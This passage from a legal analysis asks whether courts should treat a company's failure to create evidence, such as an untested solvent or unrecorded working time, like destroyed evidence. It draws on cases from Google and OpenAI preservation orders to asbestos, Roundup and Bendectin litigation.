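The Justice Department (2023) asked for sanctions over the same practice in *United States v. Google*, its internet search case. It argued that a company cannot discard a whole category of messages just because it judges them unlikely to be important. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, but he declined to impose sanctions because the presumptions the government wanted would not have changed his conclusion. He added that he did not condone Google's conduct, and that a company that relies on its employees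 to identify relevant evidence does so at its own risk.

Mehta also described how Google had trained its staff to avoid phrases that would look bad in an antitrust case and to copy lawyers into messages so that the messages might count as confidential legal advice. The spoliation rules do not cover this conduct. He was taken aback by how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail for regulators and opponents, and was not surprised that the case lacked the incriminating messages found in earlier monopoly cases. But he did not presume that employees would have written something damaging without the training. The government won on evidence of Google's contracts and market share, which Google could hardly avoid creating. A person with kidney cancer who was exposed to an untested solvent has no such substitute for the missing test results.

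In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence by keeping all output logs that it would otherwise have erased. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement, alleging in part that its chatbot, ChatGPT, reproduced their articles. Some of the proof would be in the logs of what ChatGPT had written to users. OpenAI normally erased conversations that users deleted, and the publishers argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete them.

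OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break privacy promises to millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. A more senior judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. In October Wang ended OpenAI's general duty to save new logs, effective late September, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside. The order required OpenAI to preserve logs from then on, so the court did not have to find that OpenAI had done anything wrong. Though broad, the order covered only logs that ChatGPT was producing in ordinary use, and it did not require OpenAI to test how often ChatGPT reproduces newspaper articles.

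### Whether an unrun test fits

A firm that never tested its solvent meets almost none of the requirements for spoliation. It had no test results to preserve, and when it decided not to test, no worker had fallen ill and no lawsuit was in prospect. Rule 37(e) does not apply to data that a party loses before its duty to preserve begins, so it can hardly apply to data that never existed. Even a firm that foresees lawsuits has to keep only the evidence it has. Johnson & Johnson might have had to keep the complaints about its tampons, but that duty would not have required it to study what caused them.

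The Supreme Court has drawn this line most plainly in criminal law. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate the clothing of a boy who had been sexually assaulted, and had not used a newer test on the samples. The Court held that losing potentially useful evidence violates a defendant's constitutional rights only if the police acted in bad faith, and that the police have no constitutional duty to perform any particular test. In 2000, better DNA technology cleared Larry Youngblood, whom a jury had convicted. The decision does not govern claims against manufacturers, but the case shows that failing to run a test can matter as much as destroying its results.

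The inference from a missing study to its probable results is also weaker when the study was never done. Suppose that 10 of 100 solvents cause cancer and that all their makers test them. If 6 of the 10 makers with bad results destroy them, and 2 of the 90 makers with good results lose theirs by accident, then 6 of the 8 missing studies, or 75 percent, had bad results. Now suppose that the makers decide whether to test before anyone knows which solvents are harmful. A few have suspicions, so 8 of the 10 harmful solvents go untested, against 45 of the 90 harmless ones. Only 8 of the 53 untested solvents, or 15 percent, cause cancer. The figures are invented, but the percentages differ because someone who destroys a study has usually had a chance to read it.

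The best reply starts with the man with kidney cancer, who needs a study that only the maker could have supplied and is just as badly off whether the maker shredded it or never commissioned it. In both cases the maker controlled whether the evidence would exist at his trial. Cabranes's reasoning seems to cover both, since it puts the risk on the party responsible for the gap and does not depend on what the evidence probably contained. Punishing only destruction also gives a firm a reason never to test, much as Google's staff could avoid a sanction for deleted messages by not writing them.

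Edwards, Kuh and McDonald, in a preliminary draft titled *Scientific Gerrymandering and Bifurcation*, compare spoliation with a range of corporate tactics that includes declining to research a product's risks. They concede that these tactics, which they describe as "preventing the creation of evidence", are usually not spoliation. But they see in both unequal access to information, a blameworthy way of keeping that advantage, and no way of knowing whether the missing evidence would have helped. They also point to *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case in which two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man and a shot hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose shot it was, so the court made each hunter prove that it was not his. The draft rightly does not ask courts to extend that rule to every untested chemical. One of the hunters had certainly injured the man, whereas an untested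 chemical may have injured nobody.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on what an adverse inference is for. If it is a conclusion about what the evidence contained, as the drafters of Rule 37(e) thought, a missing test supports it only when there is some sign that the firm feared the result. If it is a way of allocating risk, as Cabranes thought, the firm's motive matters much less. But even he required a duty to preserve the evidence or produce it on time. Control alone cannot be enough, because every firm controls whether to run countless studies that it has not done, and a jury that held all of them against it would be presuming the worst results with no evidence to limit the presumption.

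The duty to test that American courts impose on manufacturers is an imperfect source for the missing obligation, because it exists to protect users from injury rather than to give them evidence. The drafters of Rule 37(e) made a similar point about records that a statute or regulation requires a company to keep, since such a requirement may serve purposes unrelated to the lawsuit. This difference in purpose matters less here, because a long-term cancer study of the solvent would have looked for the very hazard that the man says made him ill, and the same results would have served both his safety and his case. However, the general duty does not identify the particular test that the firm should have run. Where a regulation or professional standard required a specific measurement or record, a court can tell exactly what is missing and who should have supplied it, which makes the situation much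 more like spoliation.

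## Cases where a defendant had a duty to measure or record

### Working time nobody recorded

Courts sometimes act against a party for failing to create evidence, most readily when the party had a legal duty to create it. The leading American example is the Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946). Each day, about 1,200 workers at a Michigan pottery plant punched a time clock, walked between 130 and 890 feet to their benches, put on aprons and prepared their tools, all without pay. The Fair Labor Standards Act required the company to record working hours, but its clocks showed only when people arrived, not how long they spent walking and preparing. The workers could offer only estimates, so an appeals court dismissed their claim.

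The Supreme Court reversed, because such strictness would reward employers for keeping bad records. An employee must prove that he did some unpaid work and offer enough evidence for a reasonable estimate of how much. The employer then has to produce exact figures or show that the estimate is unreasonable. If it does neither, the court may award an approximate sum. This shifts only the burden of production, and only on the amount owed. The justices saw no conflict with the rule against speculative damages, since the workers had certainly lost something and only the amount was in doubt. The same rule applies to an employer that honestly misjudged what counted as work.

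Despite the missing records, the workers could not recover for all of the roughly 56 minutes a day they claimed. The Court accepted a finding that production began on schedule. It also refused to count all the time between punches, because the first person in line at the clock would then have been credited with eight more minutes than the last. The remaining claims were for walking, estimated at 2 to 12 minutes a day, and for preparation. Congress excluded most walking time from the Act in 1947, but courts still use the rule of proof.

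In 2016 the Court applied this rule to workers at a Tyson Foods pork plant in Iowa who wanted overtime for putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had not recorded how long each worker took. The workers' expert timed 744 video recordings and calculated averages of 18 minutes a day in some departments and about 21 in another. SCOTUSblog's *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* reports that the justices ruled 6–2 that the workers could sue as a class and rely on the averages. According to Coffield Law's *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo*, the Court reasoned that the sample filled a gap left by Tyson's failure to keep adequate records.

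One objection, in a commentary hosted by the Cato Institute (2016), is that workers previously had to prove liability before they could estimate damages, but the Court let them use a sample for both. Overtime is due only after 40 hours a week. Suppose Tyson paid someone for 39 hours. If he took the average of 18 minutes a day over five days, he worked 40.5 hours and is owed overtime. If he took 8 minutes, he worked 39 hours and 40 minutes and is owed none. So the average could decide whether a worker had a claim. But nobody doubted that all the workers had put on the gear and that doing so took time.

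### Exposure nobody measured

In toxic injury cases, the dose is often unknown. The chemical company Alcolac opened a plant in Sedalia, Missouri, in 1978, and its neighbours soon complained of fumes and foam. In May 1980 the company agreed with the state's environmental regulator to put monitors on its chimneys. It had not done so when 31 neighbours' injury claims went to trial in 1985. No witness could say which chemical had reached a particular person on a particular day, or how much of it. Alcolac argued that without those facts the neighbours had not proved causation.

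In *Elam v. Alcolac, Inc* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals wrote that a polluter which refuses to make measurement possible "cannot complain that the measurement lacks," and it let the plant's neighbours prove their exposure indirectly. The evidence included the plant's yearly consumption of several chemicals and tests that had found traces of some of them in its waste ponds. The company had recorded 111 spills in 1981, the only year for which it kept a spill log, and former employees described many others. Residents reported fish kills and foam that blistered the skin of a woman who touched it.

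This was a modest remedy, because the neighbours kept both burdens. Missouri's highest court had already refused to make drug companies disprove causation when women harmed by the drug DES could not say which company had made the pills. The neighbours in Sedalia had not asked for this, and the judges found that Alcolac was the only reasonably possible source of the pollution. The missing monitors would have shown what people breathed, and the chemicals' toxicity was already well known. Experts on both sides agreed that the chemicals could damage several organs, although they disagreed about some conditions, such as hearing loss, for which the neighbours' experts relied on animal studies.

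English judges have gone about as far in deafness claims. Thomas Keefe was a ship's cook for more than 35 years, over 20 of them with the Isle of Man Steam Packet Company, and a test in 2004 found that noise had damaged his hearing. The company had not checked the noise on its ferries, according to Ashtons Legal's *Company forced to pay personal injury compensation for hearing damage* (2010). Keefe died before trial, and the judge found for the company. His widow won on appeal in 2010, and Manx Radio's *Steam Packet loses compensation battle* reports an award of £3,180.

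The Court of Appeal held in *Keefe* that an employer that breaches a duty to measure noise is in a weak position to argue that the noise was not excessive. Judges should treat the worker's evidence "benevolently" and the employer's critically. The worker still carries the burden of persuasion, but if he says he had to shout to be heard in the galley, the judge should be more willing to believe him.

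The same court limited the effect of *Keefe* in *Mackenzie v Alcoa* (2019). Mr Mackenzie had worked in a factory in the 1960s and 1970s, and his employer could not produce any noise surveys. He said he and his colleagues had to shout or use hand signals. An engineer used his own experience and readings from similar workplaces to estimate that the average daily noise had stayed below 90 decibels. The law firm DWF (2019) reports that the trial judge dismissed the claim because Mackenzie's account was not precise enough to displace the engineer's. A High Court judge relied on *Keefe* to reverse that decision, but the Court of Appeal restored the dismissal.

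A missing survey therefore doesn't oblige a judge to find for the worker. Its effect depends on the other evidence, and in Mackenzie's case an independent estimate partly filled the gap. Mackenzie's grounds of appeal, set out in the High Court's judgment in *Mackenzie v Alcoa Manufacturing (GB) Ltd*, asserted that Alcoa should have surveyed the site from 1963 to 2007. But Cedrec's *Appeal against decision for noise-induced hearing loss allowed* explains that no legislation required surveys until the Noise at Work Regulations 1989 came into force, and that the courts' negligence rules, drawing on earlier government guidance, required them only from about 1973 or 1974. So Alcoa broke no duty by not measuring before then. Keoghs, a firm that defends such claims, welcomed the ruling in *Lost in Time* (2019) for averting an extension of *Keefe*.

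### When causation itself is missing

Some courts have extended this approach from the size of a loss or a dose to causation. In June 1961 Morris Haft and his five-year-old son Mark drowned in a motel pool in Palm Springs, California. Another guest had seen them playing on floating rafts, and when he came back more than half an hour later he found them at the bottom of the deep end. State law required the motel either to provide a lifeguard or to post a sign warning that there was none, and it had done neither. Nobody saw them drown, and a jury found for the motel.

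In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), the Supreme Court of California ordered a new trial at which the motel would have to prove that the lack of a lifeguard did *not* cause the deaths in its pool. If it could not, the court would treat causation as established. Justice Tobriner reasoned that a lifeguard's main job is to save swimmers, but that an attentive one also sees how accidents happen, so the motel had deprived the victims' family of a witness as well as a rescuer. He compared the case with *Summers v. Tice*, in which two careless hunters each had to prove that his shot had not caused the injury, and thought the family's claim was in some ways stronger. The hunters could not have foreseen that firing at the same moment would leave the injured man unable to prove whose shot had hit him, but a motel can foresee that nobody will see some of the accidents at a pool without a lifeguard.

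The family's case rested on more than the missing lifeguard. Tobriner stressed that the known facts strongly suggested a competent lifeguard would have prevented the deaths. The weakness in his argument is that the motel could have complied with the law by putting up a sign, and there would still have been no witness to the drownings. He replied that an owner who provides neither must be held responsible for the more important omission, the lifeguard. Otherwise every such owner would say that a sign would have made no difference, and the family could hardly prove otherwise. That is a good reason to penalise the motel, but the court still held it responsible for the loss of a witness it had no duty to provide.

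The Supreme Court of Canada was more cautious in *Benhaim v. St-Germain* (2016). Marc Émond, a non-smoker in his forties, had a routine chest X-ray in 2005 that showed a suspicious mark. His doctors negligently failed to follow it up promptly, and about a year later he was diagnosed with advanced lung cancer, from which he died. Prompt tests would have shown how far the cancer had spread while it might still have been treatable. Without them, experts could only argue about whether earlier treatment would have saved him. The trial judge preferred the defence experts, who thought the cancer was probably already too advanced. Quebec's Court of Appeal held that the judge should have inferred causation against the doctors because their negligence had made it hard to prove.

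The Supreme Court restored her decision by four votes to three. The majority held that a judge *may* infer causation in such a case, even on slight evidence, but doesn't have to. The inference is a way of weighing evidence, so a judge who has heard credible evidence to the contrary can decline to draw it. The majority wanted to stop negligent doctors from benefiting from uncertainty they had created, without making them pay for deaths they had not caused. This is a permissive inference, in the terms used for the solvent claim, and it did not help the widow here.

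German law would have given her a better chance. Section 630h(5) of the Civil Code, in force since 2013, codified a rule that judges had developed over decades. It applies when a doctor fails to obtain or preserve a finding, such as a scan or a blood test, that good medical practice required at the time. The patient must show that the finding would have revealed something that called for further action, with sufficient probability, which German courts take to mean more than 50 percent. The patient must also show that ignoring such a result would have been a gross error, though the failure to obtain or preserve it need not itself have been gross. The court then presumes that the doctor's failure caused the injury, if that failure could have caused an injury of that kind, and the doctor has to prove otherwise.

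Shifting the burden of persuasion matters far more in Germany than in England or America. In an English or American court, as the solvent figures showed, it changes the result only if the evidence is evenly balanced or absent. German civil courts require something much closer to certainty from whichever side has the burden. Suppose earlier treatment would have saved 30 percent of patients like Émond. A German patient who had to prove causation would lose, but a doctor who had to disprove it would probably lose too, because a 70 percent chance that the delay made no difference falls well short of the required certainty. The presumption therefore compensates many patients whom a prompt scan would not have saved.

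Germany's Federal Court of Justice has also applied this idea to manufacturers, in a series of rulings on reusable bottles. In the first, from 1988, a lemonade bottle had burst and injured a small child. Fizzy drinks put glass under pressure, and each refill increases the risk of a crack. After a bottle bursts, it may be impossible to tell whether it cracked before or after it left the factory. The court held that a producer must inspect returned bottles and make sure of their condition before refilling them. A producer that fails to do so has to prove that the bottle was sound when it left the factory. A later ruling explained that the duty requires a reliable procedure for checking every bottle and removing the dangerous ones, but not an archive of the results.

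These rulings show that judges can require a manufacturer to check its products even when no specific statute does, and can shift the burden of persuasion to the manufacturer if it fails to check. But the shift covers only the question of when the crack appeared. Everyone already knew that cracked bottles under pressure can burst, so the manufacturer only had to check each bottle for cracks.

### Uncertainty as an injury in itself

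The legal scholars Ariel Porat and Alex Stein offered a general explanation for decisions like these in *Tort Liability under Uncertainty* (2001). They argued that a wrongdoer who leaves someone unable to prove their case has caused "evidential damage", a loss separate from the physical injury. A court can then shift the burden of persuasion to the wrongdoer or award compensation for the lost chance of proving the claim. On this view, besides losing a husband and son, Haft's family lost the evidence they needed to recover for the deaths.

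Compensation for a lost chance avoids some of the overcompensation a presumption can cause. Suppose doctors failed to scan 100 patients, each with a claim worth £100,000, and earlier treatment based on the scans could have saved 40 of them. If each patient receives £40,000, the doctors pay £4 million, the same amount they would owe if it were known which 40 could have been saved. A presumption that the doctors could not rebut would cost them £10 million. Under the ordinary burden of proof they would pay nothing, since no patient could show more than a 40 percent chance of having been saved.

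It can be hard to find a basis for the figure of 40 percent. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an English court upheld damages for an actress who had lost her chance in a beauty contest, and the judges knew that 50 finalists had been competing for 12 prizes. Records of other patients can provide a similar basis in many medical cases, but there may be nothing comparable for an untested solvent. If one such solvent in ten raised the risk of kidney cancer enough for the worker to win, the missing study would have been worth a tenth of the value of his claim. But nobody knows whether the right figure is one in ten or one in a thousand, and finding out would require testing solvents. Kennard raised the same difficulty about the lost heartbeat strips in *Cedars-Sinai*, although those records had at least existed.

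### A solvent maker with no duty to test

All of these defendants had a duty to observe or record something before the dispute arose. The man with kidney cancer cannot point to such a duty, because no regulation or agreement required the solvent's maker to run a cancer study. A manufacturer's general duty to test its products is much less definite than a duty to log hours or survey a noisy factory. *Mackenzie* also suggests that a new testing rule would not help him with the years before it took effect. If the rule had taken effect in the eighth of his ten years with the solvent, the maker would not have breached it during the first seven.

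The duties also protected the people who were suing. Employers record hours so that they pay workers properly, and motels hire lifeguards to protect swimmers. Providing evidence did not have to be a duty's main purpose, and Tobriner treated the lifeguard's role as a witness as secondary. A rule requiring cancer tests for solvents would easily count as protecting the people who use them, but a rule requiring tests of how well a solvent removes grease would not, even if those tests happened to reveal something about its toxicity.

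It is harder to say that the missing evidence about the solvent would probably have settled the point in dispute. In the other cases, the defendants had failed to record facts about the claimant's own circumstances, such as his hours, the noise around him or the state of his lungs. The general science, such as the fact that loud noise damages hearing, was mostly settled. The solvent's maker failed to research general causation, so a court that filled this gap would be supplying a scientific finding as well as a fact about one man.

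A test might well have supplied that finding. Wagner cites the cancer researcher I. Bernard Weinstein, who reported that virtually all the chemicals known to cause cancer in people also cause it in rodents. So if the solvent does cause cancer in humans, a proper rodent study would probably have shown a warning. But section 630h(5) would require the man to show that an alarming result was more likely than not, without assuming that the solvent causes cancer. If only 10 solvents in 100 cause cancer, he cannot show this for a solvent with no history of complaints. Reports of tumours among workers, or a worrying result from a cheaper screening test, might be enough. Even then, the rodent study would not show what share of the workers' cancers the solvent caused, so he would still have trouble proving specific causation.

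His employer may resemble the Steam Packet Company more than the maker does. If the employer had a duty to measure solvent vapour in the workshop and neglected it, a judge could follow *Keefe* and accept the man's own description of the fumes, which would help him prove his dose. But nobody knows what any dose of the solvent does to the kidneys, so even a generous estimate of his exposure would not prove general causation.

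If a regulator had ordered the maker to run a rodent study and the maker had ignored the order, a court would have stronger grounds to help the man. It could follow *Haft* and make the firm prove that the solvent does not cause kidney cancer, but Tobriner had strong evidence that a lifeguard would have prevented the drownings, and the man has no comparable evidence about the solvent. *Elam* suggests a smaller step, in which the court would leave the burden of proof on the man but accept weaker evidence of general causation than usual, such as studies of chemically similar solvents. Such studies can be informative. Wagner mentions a hair-dye ingredient that manufacturers introduced to replace a close chemical relative known to cause genetic mutations, and in 1980 researchers reported that the replacement caused them too.

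## What a missing safety test proves in an American product case

Manufacturers have a duty under American tort law to test their products even when no regulator orders them to. The man with kidney cancer can therefore argue that the solvent's maker broke a legal duty by not running a cancer study, though no regulator ordered one. A missing test is often good evidence that a firm was careless. But to win he must also prove that the solvent causes kidney cancer, and it is much less clear that the missing test is any evidence of that.

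### The duty to test

The best-known statement of the duty to test comes from *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products* (1973). Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation for more than thirty years and developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and then mesothelioma. He died before the trial, and a federal appeals court upheld his widow's verdict against companies that made the insulation. The court held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its field and test its products as thoroughly as their dangers warrant. The evidence suggested that none of the makers had ever studied how their insulation affected the workers who installed it.

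Lin cites many decisions that repeat the rule. In *George v. Celotex* (1990), the Second Circuit held that a manufacturer must look for every danger that science can discover. The court treated an asbestos company as knowing whatever it would have learned by running its own tests or from other companies that were testing. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, makes sellers liable if they skip reasonable testing and the omission "results in a defect that causes harm". In *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle & Co.* (1989), a federal court in Minnesota extended the duty to test beyond the sale, but only where the maker knew of a problem, was still selling or advertising the product, and already had a duty to warn of its dangers.

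By the time Borel sued, independent researchers had shown that asbestos was killing insulation workers, so he did not need the makers' tests to prove causation. The duty to test mattered because the companies said they could not have known of the danger, and the court could answer that tests would have revealed it. That answer was available only because the hazard was known by then. The law also treats the solvent's maker as knowing what a proper cancer study would have shown, but nobody knows what the result would have been.

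Lin concludes that nobody can effectively enforce the duty to test against makers of toxic products as long as claimants must prove causation. Proving causation became harder after *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check that an expert's methods are reliable before letting a jury hear the expert. Many judges have since excluded claimants' experts because the science was incomplete. Brown (2026) finds the causation requirement hardest to apply to emerging environmental illnesses, where people may have had low or mixed exposures. Lin adds that the burden of proof gives manufacturers a reason to hinder other people's research.

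### Why courts reject a separate claim

The man might try to avoid the problem by suing over the failure to test itself, but courts in several states have refused to allow this. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a woman with breast implants wanted the jury to consider whether the maker had breached a separate duty to test them. A California appeals court said no, because only the results of the missing long-term tests could link their absence to her injuries, and nobody knew what those results would have been. The highest court in Massachusetts had reached the same conclusion a year earlier in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare*, another implant case. It held that a failure to test can support a claim of bad design, a manufacturing fault or inadequate warning, but is not a ground of liability by itself.

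Lin also cites *Burton v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2005) and *Burley v. Kytec* (2007), a case against a maker of sports equipment, for the rule that a claimant must show that the failure to test caused the harm. This means showing that an adequate test would have revealed the hazard, that the maker would have responded by changing the product, warning people or withdrawing it, and that this response would have prevented the harm to the claimant.

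For many products this is easy to show. If a ladder's rung snaps, an engineer can load another ladder of the same model with weights and learn in an afternoon what the maker's test would have found. The equivalent study for the solvent costs millions of dollars and takes years. The same rule is therefore a small burden for the ladder's owner but can defeat the solvent user's whole case.

The courts' position is logical when it is clear what a test would have revealed. A separate claim for failure to test then adds nothing, because the claimant can sue over any defect the test would have revealed, and skipping a test that would have revealed nothing did no harm. But the position doesn't cover cases in which nobody can tell what the test would have revealed, and in those cases the claimant gets the same result as if the test had shown the product to be safe.

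Dropping the causation requirement would let nearly anyone who fell ill blame one of the many untested chemicals on the market. Bernstein (2009) argues in *Getting to Causation in Toxic Tort Cases* that claimants must prove actual causation, not merely exposure to a risk, and that reversing the burden would let in all kinds of speculative claims. His prediction that the consequences could be "devastating" for Americans' well-being is sweeping, but the narrower worry is sound, since a claim for not testing would make firms pay for background cases of disease on a very large scale.

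### Carelessness and punishment

Once a claimant can prove causation, a missing test becomes much more useful. The Massachusetts court that refused a separate claim in *Vassallo* still upheld the verdict for the woman who had sued. An Illinois appeals court in 2005 upheld a finding that several companies had breached their duty to investigate the health hazards of welding. (The case, *Elam v. Lincoln Electric*, has nothing to do with *Elam v. Alcolac*.)

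A failure to test can also lead to punitive damages, which a jury adds to compensation to punish especially bad conduct. In *Hopkins v. Dow Corning* (1994), a federal appeals court upheld an award of $840,000 in compensation and $6.5 million in punitive damages to a woman who blamed her illness on silicone breast implants. According to Wagner, there was evidence that the company had rushed the implants into production, tested them inadequately and ignored what it knew about their effects on health. Juries added punitive damages in two-thirds of the verdicts for women with implants, and the median punitive award was the largest in any mass litigation up to that time.

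Wagner describes the evidence of causation in *Hopkins* as generally weak, and later research did not strengthen it. In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reviewed the studies and found no convincing evidence that silicone implants cause connective tissue disease, the kind of illness Hopkins had. The jury may have judged the company's conduct correctly but been wrong that its implants caused Hopkins's illness.

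### When a missing test is evidence of danger

Jurors might think that a firm would have tested its product if it had expected good results. How much this should count depends on how often other firms skip the test. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 products are dangerous, and that the makers of dangerous products skip the relevant test 90 percent of the time. The table compares the case where the makers of safe products usually skip it too with the case where they rarely do.

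| | Makers of safe products skip the test 60 percent of the time | Makers of safe products skip it 5 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous products without a test | 90 | 90 |
| Safe products without a test | 540 | 45 |
| Chance that an untested product is dangerous | 14 percent | 67 percent |

If most firms don't test, learning that a particular firm didn't test raises the chance that its product is dangerous only from 10 percent to about 14 percent. If nearly every maker of a safe product tests, learning this raises the chance to 67 percent. With these figures, the chance exceeds 50 percent only if makers of safe products skip the test less than 10 percent of the time.

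To infer danger from a missing test, a juror needs reason to believe both that firms in the industry normally test and that this firm had some warning of the result. The example assumes that makers of dangerous products skip the test more often than other firms, which they can do only if they have some idea of what it would find. If 5 percent of all makers instead skipped the test because they were short of money, 5 dangerous products and 45 safe ones would go untested, and the chance that an untested product is dangerous would stay at 10 percent.

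A missing cancer study would stand out for a drug or a pesticide, but a juror can infer very little from a missing study of an industrial solvent. This is awkward, because the inference is weakest in the industries where testing is rarest.

The 67 percent is also only the chance that a product is dangerous in some way. If a third of dangerous solvents cause kidney cancer, the chance that this one does is about 22 percent, before counting the man's own illness as evidence. He would still have to prove specific causation.

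A missing test can be strong evidence that a company was careless without being evidence that its product was dangerous. If no maker of asbestos insulation studied its effects, a juror could learn nothing about the danger of one brand from its maker's failure to test. Each company was still careless, because a whole industry can fall below the standard the law requires.

### The Roundup trials

In the litigation over Roundup, Monsanto's weedkiller, a court had to decide whether jurors should hear about a company's conduct while deciding causation. People with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, accused Monsanto of much more than failing to test. They alleged that it had secretly written scientific articles that appeared under academics' names, attacked researchers and stopped studies that were going badly.

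In August 2018 a California jury awarded Dewayne Johnson $289 million in his Roundup cancer case against Monsanto. Insurance Journal's *Judge Grants Monsanto Request Limiting Evidence in Roundup Cancer Claims Trials* (2019) reports that a judge later cut this to $78 million. According to Courthouse News, Monsanto complained that inflammatory evidence had overwhelmed the science. Before the next trial, Edwin Hardeman's federal case, Monsanto asked Judge Vince Chhabria to have the jury decide causation first and hear about the company's conduct only if Hardeman won on causation.

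Chhabria agreed in January 2019, in *Pretrial Order No. 61* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He accepted that this kind of split was unusual and called for caution. But he thought Monsanto's attempts to influence regulators and public opinion were "mostly a distraction" from the question of whether glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, had caused someone's cancer. He made an exception for evidence that Monsanto had manipulated the *outcome* of scientific studies, which jurors might hear while deciding causation. Hardeman's lawyers had objected that jurors would wonder how a dangerous product had stayed on the market for decades. Chhabria's answer was to instruct jurors not to defer to regulators.

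A test that a company never ran is hard to place on either side of his line. There is no outcome to manipulate. The company's reasons for not running the test show mainly what it knew or feared, which he generally left for the second phase. Under his approach, jurors deciding causation would presumably learn that no study existed but not why.

In *Scientific Gerrymandering & Bifurcation*, the published version of the draft that compared such tactics with spoliation, Kuh, Edwards and McDonald (2021) argue that this approach rewards companies twice. A company can hold back research that would connect its product with an illness, then win the first phase because the research is thin. They also point out that Chhabria generally allowed evidence of manipulation in the first phase only if Monsanto relied on the study in question, so Monsanto could keep the evidence out by not mentioning the study.

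An obvious objection is that a company's behaviour cannot make its product more toxic. Monsanto's lawyers called the conduct evidence a sideshow that did not help to establish "what the science shows". Kuh and her co-authors agree that if a company ran a smear campaign against a researcher who had found that its chemical gives rodents tumours, the campaign would not make the chemical any more likely to cause cancer. But they say it may explain why other scientists ignored her work and few followed it up, so jurors who know about the campaign will not mistake a shortage of studies for a sign of safety. Jurors might also infer that the company attacked her because it thought she was right.

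Under American law, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters more or less probable. Seeing someone from the weather office take an umbrella to work is a reason to expect rain, even though the umbrella doesn't cause it. Kuh and her co-authors are right that a company's conduct can be evidence in the same way, as long as the company has information about its product's risks. A company that attacks a study of its own product has read the study, but one that never tests may know no more about the product's safety than anyone else.

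Their other argument helps the solvent user more. A company that points to the lack of studies linking its product to cancer is relying on a gap it could have filled, so jurors should not treat the gap as evidence of safety. That weakens the company's defence but adds nothing to the claimant's proof. The solvent user has no expert evidence on general causation, so a judge would end his case before jurors could consider that defence.

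A judge may still exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Chhabria relied on this rule when he told Hardeman's lawyers that he was keeping one disputed email out of the first phase, though he was not calling it irrelevant. Kuh and her co-authors would accept some wrong verdicts. They argue that obstructing research is wrong even if the chemical turns out to be harmless, because people exposed to it live in fear for longer. That is a reason to make the company pay someone, but it doesn't justify compensating one patient for a cancer the chemical may not have caused while healthy people who worried for years get nothing.

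Hardeman won anyway. Chhabria recalled in *Delmore-Barton v. Monsanto Company* that the jury deliberated for several days before deciding causation in Hardeman's favour. It then awarded him about $80 million, which the judge cut to about $25 million, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in 2021. In *Pretrial Order No. 159* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2019), Chhabria rejected Monsanto's request for a new trial on issues other than damages, and noted that the causation evidence at trial was not materially different in quality from the evidence he had reviewed beforehand. The verdict shows that a claimant with admissible experts can win without most of the conduct evidence, though we can't tell from it how often claimants with weaker experts would lose without that evidence.

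### Whether juries already punish firms for not testing

Some scholars think jurors already hold missing tests against firms, regardless of the law on causation. Their main example is Bendectin, the morning-sickness drug that parents blamed for birth defects. Its maker, Merrell, had done few safety studies, and none before it began selling the drug. In 1967 and 1968, after the thalidomide disaster, it first studied whether Bendectin caused birth defects. Animals on higher doses seemed to do worse, but Merrell's researchers reported no effect and did no statistical analysis. The US government had also prosecuted Merrell and three of its scientists for withholding data about another drug, MER/29.

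In 1991 a Texas jury awarded the Havner family $3.75 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages. State law capped punitive damages at four times compensation, so the judge reduced them to $15 million. Joseph Sanders then surveyed several jurors and, according to Wagner, found that they had confused negligence with causation and had spent more time on Merrell's scientific misconduct than on any other evidence. Sanders thought the jury instructions might be partly to blame. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court threw out the whole award because the scientific evidence of causation was legally insufficient.

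Edwards and colleagues quote two law professors who explain jury verdicts in such cases similarly but disagree about what the law should require. Margaret Berger, who wanted courts to stop requiring victims of careless firms to prove general causation, thought that Merrell's failure to test "seemingly explains" the many verdicts against it despite strong evidence that the drug was harmless. David Bernstein, who wants courts to insist on proof of causation, wrote that juries often find against manufacturers without enough evidence of causation in order to punish them. Wagner read such verdicts the same way and noted that the firm's neglect of testing was often bad enough to justify punitive damages as well.

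Wagner's pattern is suggestive, but it comes from cases that claimants won. To know whether neglect of testing changes verdicts, we would also need to count the careless firms that juries cleared. Merrell was one such firm. In 1985, an Ohio jury that heard only the causation question found for the company in a trial joining more than 1,100 cases.

Experiments provide better evidence. Kenneth Bordens and Irwin Horowitz presented a complex injury case to experimental juries in different formats. Juries that decided causation without hearing about the company's negligence were less likely to find for the claimants than juries that heard everything together or heard about negligence first. The researchers suggested that jurors reason by building a story, and that splitting the trial makes this harder. Juries that heard causation alone fell back on cruder ideas, such as a big company against the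 little guy. Evidence about a company's conduct therefore seems to affect findings on causation, but the experiments can't show whether jurors were drawing a reasonable inference, punishing the company or simply confused.

A finding that Bendectin caused birth defects was probably wrong, whatever the jurors' reasoning. The missing early studies mattered less as epidemiologists studied the drug, and their results favoured Merrell. Edward Cheng, an evidence scholar, thinks courts were right to dismiss the claims, according to Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog. Merrell stopped selling Bendectin in 1983, and in 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a morning-sickness drug with the same two active ingredients. If courts had presumed that the missing studies were unfavourable and ignored the later research, they would have made Merrell pay for birth defects that its drug almost certainly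 did not cause.

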